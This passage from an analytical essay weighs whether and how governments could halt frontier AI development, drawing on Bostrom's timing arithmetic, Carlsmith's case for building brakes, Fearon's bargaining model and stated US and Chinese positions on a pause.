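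Grace also asks why people today should trust themselves so much more than people in the future. Someone who refuses to halt because later generations might never restart is accepting a huge risk to keep the decision with people today. This is a good point, but a halt could last forever in two different ways. People might want to resume but be unable to, because someone vetoes it or the industry no longer exists, in which case they have lost the choice. Or they might be able to resume, understand superintelligence better than anyone does now, and decide they don't want it. wolajacy would consider both outcomes terrible, but in the second people would have had the choice that Krueger promised them.

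People who die during a halt would have no say in the later decision about whether to resume, and some of them may have had the most to gain from resuming early.

### People who can't wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His reason is that everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and ageing itself.

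His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they could expect to live for about another 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%. Few people would press the button at 90%, and the calculation doesn't say that they should do it today. It says that if long life is all that matters, never building is worth very little, about 0.03 on the scale of the worked example. With a risk of 20%, the chance of resuming would then have to be above 88% for the halt to win, and with a risk of 50% it would have to be above 54%.

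The length of the halt matters just as much on this view. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, about 60 million people. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, then at a risk of 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. The 5% loss from delay in the worked example corresponds to about seven years of deaths. If research could bring the risk down from 20% to 5%, people alive today should be willing to wait up to about two decades. So even someone who cares only about the living can support quite a long halt, provided the research works.

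Bostrom prefers a different order from Krueger's. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban even if nobody formally made it one.

In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a 2026 post, Grace argues against waiting until the last moment, because stopping takes time and AI would keep getting more dangerous while governments organised a halt. Grace also argues that nobody can say how dangerous the newest models are, so by the time everyone was sure of the danger, it would be very late to begin. Bostrom's plan requires people to recognise the last safe stopping point and to be able to stop when they reach it.

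The 1,400 years are also speculative, and some readers complained that the calculation ignores ordinary medicine. Biotechnology might make great progress during a halt, which would make never building superintelligence less of a loss, especially for people in their thirties. Most people also care about what happens to the world after they die. Bostrom acknowledges the limits of his approach. He had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, but says it might never get done.

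This choice of perspective explains a lot of the disagreement between Bostrom and Grace. A halt that ends after a hundred years takes little from humanity compared with the thousands of years it might still have, but almost everyone alive when the halt began would die before it ended, so for them it would be permanent. Two people could agree on every probability in the worked example and still want halts of very different lengths if only one of them counts future generations.

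### Building the brakes

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes seriously the arguments both for and against restraint. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, starts from the fact that making each generation of AI safe takes time. He argues that someone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but who opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die in the cases where slowing down is necessary.

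Carlsmith recognises that delay would deny benefits to people alive today and leave civilisation exposed for longer to other dangers that safe superintelligence might protect against. He still thinks the case for being *able* to stop is quite strong. This applies option value one step earlier than Krueger does, since governments can build the ability to stop before deciding whether to halt, then use it if stronger evidence of danger appears. An employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* without wanting a halt now could agree with nearly all of this.

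Carlsmith separates two jobs an international agreement might do. Red-lighting means stopping further progress, and green-lighting means approving the next step once it is safe enough. He considers the idea of red-lighting first and working out the rest once the situation is more secure, which is very close to Krueger's position. He worries that unless the red light works everywhere for a long time, questions about safety research and approval could become urgent quite quickly.

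A halt might not work everywhere, because research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than data centres full of chips. As algorithms improve, any chips the inspectors missed can do more. antra thinks a halt would last three or four years at most before somebody defects. Few people outside the leading companies study new training methods now, antra argues, because those companies will probably find them first, but a ban would make secret research far more rewarding. This is a guess about how people would respond, but a reasonable one, and it makes Krueger's open-ended timetable look optimistic.

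antra's two predictions seem to contradict each other, since one says that a halt could never end and the other that it could not last. They could both come true if they apply to different people. Governments that respected the agreement might find it politically impossible to lift, while someone who ignored it went ahead. That would be worse than either prediction alone, because the choice about superintelligence would pass to whoever was most willing to cheat.

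antra also asks who would bet on a halt if there were a 50% chance of good regulation and a 50% chance of rules that did permanent damage, and answers that only a real pessimist would. The worked example roughly agrees. If a halt has a 50% chance of never ending, it is worth about 0.6, which is worse than building now at a risk of 20% and better at a risk of 50%. But antra also sees value in futures where humans have lost power to AI, as long as life and many kinds of minds survive. People who would count that as a catastrophe should put p higher than antra does.

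Approving further AI development creates problems, which is a reason to postpone doing so. Carlsmith expects countries would struggle to evaluate and approve each other's AI systems without sharing algorithms and other secrets. A joint body might also concentrate AI development in fewer hands. Even so, he thinks agreements should probably leave room for safety research and for approving further progress.

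### What if it ends too soon?

A halt could also end before anyone has made superintelligence safe. During the halt, companies might stockpile chips and ideas that they aren't allowed to combine in a large training run. Researchers call this an overhang, and it could cause progress to jump when the halt ends.

Suppose the largest training runs would have grown fourfold each year, and a three-year halt stops the runs but lets companies keep buying chips at the same rate. The first run after the halt could be 64 times as large as the last one before it. Without the halt, companies would have built models at 4 and 16 times the size on the way, and researchers could have studied each for signs of trouble. Carlsmith worries as much about society, which would have had no chance to adapt to the built-up progress.

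Suppose, in the worked example, that there is a 60% chance that the halt ends in an orderly way, a 10% chance that it never ends, and a 30% chance that it collapses early and the jump raises the risk of extinction from 20% to 30%. With the same loss from delay and v at 0.3, the halt is worth about 0.77, slightly less than building now. For someone who puts the initial risk at 50% and expects a collapse to raise it to 60%, the halt is worth about 0.69, which is still much better than building now.

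Unfortunately, protecting against a jump makes the halt more likely to last. If governments dismantle the chip factories, as Krueger proposes, nobody can stockpile chips, but it could take a decade or more to start again. If companies keep their data centres and keep buying hardware, they can resume within weeks, with a large overhang. A rule that lets training runs grow only gradually after the halt would help with both problems. But governments would have to agree on it before companies had a stockpile waiting, so they would need to settle part of what happens afterwards fairly early.

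A halt that ended early might also do political damage by discrediting the idea of pausing. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a failed campaign having this effect. If campaigners called for a pause before GPT-5 and didn't get one, and several models then came out without disaster, the idea could be ridiculed just before people really needed it.

Grace expects the opposite. In *AI pause the case for ASAP* she argues that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because governments would have built the machinery and people would have seen that stopping is possible. One reader replied that the Covid lockdowns may have left people less willing to accept such measures, even though scientists learned a lot. Another pointed out that lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, whereas most people would barely notice a pause in AI research. That is probably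 true of a pause in training the next model, but much less true of a halt that wiped out a large part of people's pensions or took away the AI tools they use at work.

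## Can rival governments stop without settling who leads afterwards?

A voter can support a halt without knowing which company will be ahead when it ends. The American and Chinese governments would find this harder, because each may expect the restart to leave it stronger or weaker than its rival. If they insist on settling who will lead before they stop, the stop-first argument could work for campaigners but fail with the two governments that matter most.

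### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

In the 1980s and 1990s, many political scientists thought that countries cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. They called this expectation the shadow of the future. It gives a country reason to keep its word, because cheating today may lose it the benefits of cooperation for years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agreed that a long shadow makes a deal easier to enforce, but argued that it also makes governments bargain harder over the terms, because they will have to live with those terms for longer.

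His model has two stages. In the first, two countries choose between two possible deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each has a favourite and waits for the other to give in. While they wait, neither gets the benefits of cooperation. The second stage starts when one country gives in and the deal begins. Each country can then cheat for a while before the other notices.

Suppose the better terms are worth 1 a year to a country, and that it would lose 3 in total by holding out for them. In a 20-year deal the better terms are worth 20, so holding out is worthwhile if there is more than a 15% chance that the rival will give in. In a two-year deal they are worth only 2, so holding out leaves the country worse off even if the rival is certain to give in. Counting each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's would reduce the 20 to about 8.8. The country would then need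 a 34% chance that the rival will give in, which a stubborn government could easily believe it had.

Its rival can do the same sum, so both may hold out and pay for it. When there is a delay in Fearon's model, it lasts on average

delay = G / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − G))

Here G is the yearly gap between the better and the worse terms, on a scale where the benefits the two countries divide add up to 1 a year. Without a deal, the countries lose c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount the future at a yearly rate r. The average delay is one year if G is 1, each country loses 5 a year and r is 10%. It is five years if they care more about the future and r is only 2%.

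The formula also supports Krueger's case. If each country lost 50 a year without a deal instead of 5, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would drop from a year to about five weeks. Two governments that believed extinction was more likely than not would consider every month without a deal extremely harmful, and should accept almost any terms. Fearon's argument is a bigger problem for a halt between governments that are only moderately worried.

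The assumption that only two deals are possible is restrictive. When governments can compromise between them, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict delays just as long, and Fearon says the theory can't settle which prediction is right. Governments could divide some things in an AI deal, such as the number of chips each may keep, but being the first to build superintelligence is harder to share.

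Fearon also cites many case studies of arms, trade and finance in which governments found agreeing on terms at least as hard as dealing with the fear of cheating. But he warns that governments bargain seriously only if they think they can enforce the result. Where cheating is the main problem, the talks may never get far enough for anyone to study them. That could easily happen with AI, since a secret training run may be harder to spot than a new tariff.

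### A short halt that can be renewed

A two-year halt should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent settlement. This suits the stop-first argument, because governments could stop for two years and postpone the harder bargaining. But countries also have more reason to break a short deal. Suppose the halt is worth 2 a year to each country, compared with having no deal, and cheating brings a one-off gain of 5 before the rival notices and quits. A country that cheats at the start of a 20-year halt gives up nearly 40 to gain 5, while one that cheats at the start of a two-year halt gives up less than 4 for the same gain.

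Better inspections would help, because the sooner a country is caught cheating, the less it gains. But in the last few months of a halt, each country has little left to lose by cheating, and its companies may already be preparing to race.

If the halt is renewable, a cheat also loses the later renewals, so countries have more reason to keep their word. They also have more to bargain over, since a government that gets good terms for the first two years will probably ask for the same terms again. If the terms have a chance h of carrying over at each renewal, and the halt can be renewed indefinitely, they last on average

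2 / (1 − h) years

When h is one in three, this comes to three years, the point at which holding out becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. When h is 90%, it comes to 20 years, and the governments are in effect negotiating a 20-year deal. A renewable halt therefore works best if the halt is likely to continue but its first terms are not.

Governments could state in the agreement that its first limits on chips and first voting rules set no precedent. The Antarctic Treaty has a similar clause, which says that nothing a country does under the treaty strengthens or weakens any claim to territory. Such a clause would be less reassuring for AI than it was in Antarctica, because a lead in AI can grow or disappear during the halt, and no clause can restore a lost one.

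A short halt doesn't remove the fear of what a rival will do with its lead. Fearon separates ordinary bargaining over terms from the worry that the other country will use its gains to threaten you later. Better terms may not fix that worry, because the other country can't credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger. Fearon found little evidence of this worry in trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan, but with superintelligence it could be the main problem. A country that accepts slightly worse terms for two years loses little unless its rival restarts first and stays ahead for good.

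### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump talks as if the race will have a winner. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Sam Altman had tried a different incentive, suggesting that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

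The two presidents met in Washington later that month. Afterwards Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI. He explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

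China's foreign ministry was also unenthusiastic about slowing down, but left more room for talks. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American executives' calls on 14 September by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He also said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. By the end of the month China was willing to keep talking to the American government about AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*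 (2026).

Neither government objected in these statements that a halt would lack exit conditions. This is only weak evidence that exit conditions don't matter to them, because a government that doesn't want a deal has no reason to negotiate how it ends. Trump objected that America is winning. In Fearon's model, the country that loses least without a deal can hold out longest, and Trump spoke as if America would lose nothing.

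ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Before taking a halt seriously, a Chinese official who believes this would want to know what happens when development resumes.

### What each would want to know

Neither government has published a list of demands for a halt, but their positions suggest some of the questions they would ask.

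| Issue | The United States might ask | China might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The lead | Will China catch up while American companies wait? | Will a halt keep China in second place? |
| Chips | Can China build up a stock for the restart? | Will the United States lift its export controls? |
| Research staff | Will Chinese researchers carry on in secret? | Will American companies keep their teams ready? |
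| The restart | Can other countries keep American companies closed? | Can Washington refuse to restart for as long as it is ahead? |

The American lead appears to be about six months. A reader commenting under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April. This compares only two released models, so the gap between the best unreleased ones could be quite different.

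Whether American companies keep their six-month lead depends on the kind of halt. If everyone freezes where they are, the lead lasts until the restart, but if everyone may build up to the same ceiling, Chinese companies can catch up while the Americans wait. Each government could call its preferred version fair, and both versions would stop the most dangerous systems. These two kinds of halt are a good real example of the two deals in Fearon's model.

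Chips are harder to freeze, since factories can go on making them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If it kept these export controls during a halt, American companies could start again with far more computing power than Chinese ones. If it lifted them, China could stockpile chips. MIRI's draft agreement would put large groups of chips under inspection, which would make it safer to lift the controls. But inspections can't stop a government from using its chips after it leaves the agreement.

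Research staff may be the hardest to track. If companies moved their researchers to alignment and product work, as Irving suggests, they could presumably move them back within weeks. Inspectors can count a building's chips much more easily than they can tell whether a mathematician employed to improve safety is also thinking about faster training. Each government would probably suspect the other of secretly paying a team to continue.

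Even a rule that treats both countries equally could favour one of them. If both must approve the restart, as under MIRI's draft, the leading country could keep its lead indefinitely after a freeze by refusing. The same rule would be much fairer under a common ceiling, because the country behind might have caught up before the restart. China also wants the United Nations to play the main role, which fits poorly with a council of two governments.

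The governments would have to agree on some terms of the restart, such as whether they begin from the same level and what happens to the chips. They could leave open when to restart and what kind of society to aim for.

### Slow down at home, or stop and negotiate?

Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland disagree about how much the United States can do alone. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

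The first reason is mainly an argument against a halt that China doesn't join, which may be why Amodei could later tell reporters that he would back a verifiable global pause. The other two reasons would apply even if China stopped too.

Amodei wants the United States to slow its own companies and coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills on chips. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build better ones.

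Lifland estimates that this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a six-month lead, the United States could just about wait that long alone and stay ahead. But Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

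Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is also longer than six months. To gain that much time, he would need either a deal with China or a much longer lead. Keeping the export controls might provide the lead, but it would make Chinese officials more suspicious of a deal.

A very one-sided deal would be harder to enforce as well. In Fearon's model of a deal with no end date, a country keeps its word if

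r × d ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − s))

where d is the time it takes to detect cheating, a is the yearly gain from cheating until then, c is the yearly cost of having no deal and s is the country's yearly share of the benefits. Suppose a is 10, c is 1 and r is 10%. If the two countries split the benefits equally, inspectors have about 18 months to catch a cheat before cheating pays. If one country gets only a tenth, they have about 13 months to catch that country. So America might do better with a fairer deal, even if it is powerful enough to insist on an unfair one.

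Lifland's plan to stop American research before negotiating would be a good answer to people who think the slowdown is a trick, because America would be putting its own lead at risk. But it would also shift the advantage of waiting to China. If Chinese companies kept up their pace while American research was stopped, the six-month lead would be gone in about six months, or somewhat later if new advances are harder to make than to copy. Chinese negotiators could drag out the talks and expect better terms each month.

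Lifland's fallback, a slow restart if the talks fail, is meant to limit this danger, and the United States would also try to slow China down. It would be hard to tell a government determined to race from one that is merely negotiating slowly. A public three-month deadline would help, though it could use up half the lead.

### If others refuse to join

Krueger puts off planning for what follows a successful halt, while Lifland's fallback is for when one country stops and others don't. A government can leave the plan for after a halt until later, because nobody gains by moving first while everyone has stopped. But it can't safely put off planning for a halt that its rivals don't join, since one of them may overtake it while it decides what to do.

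A fallback requires much less agreement about the future. People who never want superintelligence and people who want it once it is safe could both accept a rule such as "resume if China hasn't stopped by June", although the first group would dislike using it.

AI companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Scott Alexander's "Against SURA", published in October 2026, criticises a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes this strategy as leaving a company that is recklessly building dangerous AI, then explaining the danger to governments and the media. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

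The dispute is about what to do if both of these fail. Buterin says Alexander wants to keep a "plan C" available, in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as racing for dominance, since both plans rely on the good people getting there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also rejects Alexander's argument, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

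Irving answered in November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a stronger version, a company would pause but resume training if others didn't follow. It would risk some of its lead but wouldn't leave the race for good, so Alexander's worry about handing the future to less careful companies would apply much less. Irving admits that this kind of pause isn't necessarily easier to get than an unconditional one, because a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, and companies rarely do that.

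Governments would have the same trouble with evidence. If China announced a halt but kept inspectors out, officials in Washington could argue for months about whether it had joined. The two governments could avoid some of this argument by choosing a condition everyone can see, such as inspectors at work in the largest data centres of both countries by a certain date.
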